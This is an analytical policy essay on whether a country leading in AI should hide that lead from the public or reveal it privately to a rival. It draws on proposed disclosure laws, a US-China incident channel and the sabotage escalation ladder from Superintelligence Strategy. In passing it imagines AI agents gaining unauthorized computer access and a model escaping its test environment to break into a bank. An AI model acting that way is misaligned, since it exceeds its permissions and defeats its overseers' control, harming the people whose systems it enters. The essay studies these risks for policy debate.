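- Anthropic's draft bill would require public reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and have companies report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state disclosure laws.
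- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in the House on 25 June that would make developers report models' dangerous capabilities.
- A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in late October.

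The last proposal would probably do the most to uncover a hidden lead, because a model that speeds up research is the kind a company would most want to keep internal. A duty that began only at release would miss such a model. If any of these measures also protects employees who speak up, it would raise the chance of a leak each month.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to set up a private way to talk about AI. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents". The Chinese government said it respected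 the American wording. The difference is probably harmless, but a warning about a dangerous system would have to be much more precise than either term.

The channel's rules were vague from the start. The Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and nobody had settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes,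 2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips.

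The experts VOA interviewed expect the channel to cover accidents and attacks, not who is ahead in AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country might trigger a notification. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

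A government cannot report an AI accident without revealing something about what the AI can do. If American officials told Beijing that a model had escaped from its test environment and broken into a bank, they would also reveal that they had a model capable of this. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Shared testing methods might help even more than the channel, because each side would better understand the other's results.

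These contacts make it more practical for an AI leader to inform a rival privately, but they would not prevent others from finding out. The rival might also read an unexpected message about a powerful new system as a threat.

### The case for telling only the rival

The main argument for not telling the public comes from Carson's account of hawks. If voters learned that a rival had an overwhelming AI system, they might demand a crash program, an attack on the rival's data centers or retaliation for some earlier incident. A leader who learned the same thing privately could negotiate, improve the country's computer defenses or wait. The leader could also accept limits without appearing to give in.

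Nobody has tested this on AI, and the events of 2026 make the public look less hawkish than the argument assumes. In the weeks before the September summit, prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces" and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Secrecy might therefore protect a leader from people who want restraint, as it did in the bombing of Cambodia, rather than from people who want to escalate. But ordinary voters could react quite differently from these prominent people to news that a rival had pulled ahead.

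A temporary secret can have another benefit. AI Frontiers suggests that the months before a model's release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", during which security companies use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get something similar. This is a good reason to delay the release, but a much weaker reason to hide the model's existence.

### A lead with no visible limit

A covert intervention can signal restraint because the rival can see a larger option that the sender is not using, such as the Soviet ground divisions that stayed out of Korea. An AI lead has no obvious equivalent, because a demonstration shows some of what the leader can do but the rival still has to guess what the leader is holding back.

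That could make the rival more likely to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, the rival thinks there is a 4 percent chance the leader's AI is decisive, meaning it would let the leader dominate everyone else. By waiting, the rival loses 500 if the AI is decisive and nothing otherwise. It can reliably stop the project by sabotage, but expects to lose 30 through retaliation. So the rival does better to wait if it puts the chance of a decisive AI below 6 percent.

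The leader could now give a private demonstration. A leader with a decisive system could always do this, and a leader without one could do it 40 percent of the time. Afterward, the leader might admit inspectors, who would recognize a decisive system 80 percent of the time and never report one that didn't exist.

| What the rival has seen | Chance that the AI is decisive | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
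|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 20 | Wait |
| The demonstration | 9.4% | 47 | Sabotage |
| The demonstration, then an inspection that finds nothing | 2.0% | 10 | Wait |

The leader meant to deter the rival but provoked it instead. The inspection reassures the rival by giving some evidence of the limits of the leader's capabilities. But the inspectors would need enough access to recognize a decisive system, and the leader might see that access as an invitation to steal it.

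AI can also improve after the demonstration. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of development into a year. At that rate, the AI would make about 20 months of ordinary progress in the two months after a demonstration. The rival might worry more about other technologies that the AI could invent. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so that new submarines would face detection methods their designers never expected. A country that relies on submarines for its nuclear deterrent might not want to wait to find out whether that happens.

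The leader could promise to keep to certain limits. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in any military decisions AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Schelling thought enemies could agree on simple limits like this, such as not crossing a river or not using gas, but it is almost impossible to tell from outside whether this one is being kept. Two governments could watch the same missile strike without being able to tell whether a person had approved it.

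Fear does not always lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but never did. An AI leader's rival might hold back because it expects to catch up within months or fears nuclear retaliation.

Leaks might help an AI leader reassure its rival, if Yoder and Spaniel's reasoning about concealment applies to AI. American companies have thousands of talkative employees, so Beijing is more likely to hear about a secret bid for dominance than if a few dozen soldiers ran the project underground. An AI leader that became secretive enough to keep the public from finding out would also become harder for its rival to trust.

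### Spying and sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act on such fears. They argue that major powers will not accept being far behind in AI, because they would be in danger whether or not the leader kept control of its system. Each would therefore sabotage any rival project that seemed about to achieve dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and describe possible actions in order of escalation. The last column of the table below is an inference from the military cases.

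| Step | Examples | Would the public notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | Probably not |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or power plants | Probably |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or power plants | Yes |
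| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats against unrelated targets | Yes |

The first two steps look a lot like covert intervention, because both governments can avoid a public quarrel. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that some cyberattacks leave few traces and can disrupt a project with little diplomatic damage.

They also say that each side's readiness to sabotage the other must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. That is hard to reconcile with attacks that nobody can recognize. They point out that the unpredictability of training a large model gives saboteurs cover, but it would also confuse the victim. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is sabotaging its training run, that sabotage always ruins a run, and that 10 percent of other runs fail by accident. After a failure, the leader should put the chance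 of sabotage at about 34 percent, which is too high to ignore but doesn't justify retaliation. The leader might try again without realizing it had been warned, or blame the rival for its own engineers' mistake.

The two ideas can coexist if governments know about each other's general readiness to attack but can deny particular attacks. The Soviet and American navies had something like that understanding about submarines. In principle, governments could keep such an understanding to themselves. But the theory's publication has already made it public, and the general readiness is the part that most needs to be clear.

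Secrecy makes this standoff more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumors alone could make a state fear that its rival is about to take a dangerous gamble. They want governments to supplement spying with inspections, partly so that a rival can tell a threatening project from a data center that runs consumer services. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a project on site and report only whether it complied with agreed limits, which would reduce the risk of theft. They call this idea speculative, and it would also require each government to trust an inspector that the other might have tampered with.

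Much depends on whether sabotage is as easy as they think. They argue that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. But a company that kept several copies of a model could recover from the loss of one, and a rival that had damaged a project might not know whether the damage would last.

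### What the public would lose

Hiding an AI lead from the public would do harm even if governments were on good terms. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. If voters don't know that a model exists, they can't ask who is using it or for what.

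Covert wars raise the same problem of accountability, but the people making decisions about a secret AI lead might be neither elected nor appointed by elected officials. A company could use a model for its own research, tell a few officials and let them inform a rival, while most legislators knew nothing. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that policymakers were "flying blind" about the systems inside private companies.

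Giving the government access would solve only part of this. The America First Policy Institute proposes that companies report their most capable models to agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury, perhaps every month. Officials could then prepare defenses and decide what to tell Beijing. But the public would depend on those officials to judge the danger and the companies' conduct, without knowing what the companies had reported.

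Governments and companies could publish what a model can do and keep the methods and the model itself secret. Restricted releases already work roughly this way. Doing this means giving up the chance to tell a rival something the public doesn't know, but it lets outsiders debate whether the restrictions are sensible. When the Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, people could criticize the decision because they knew the models existed.
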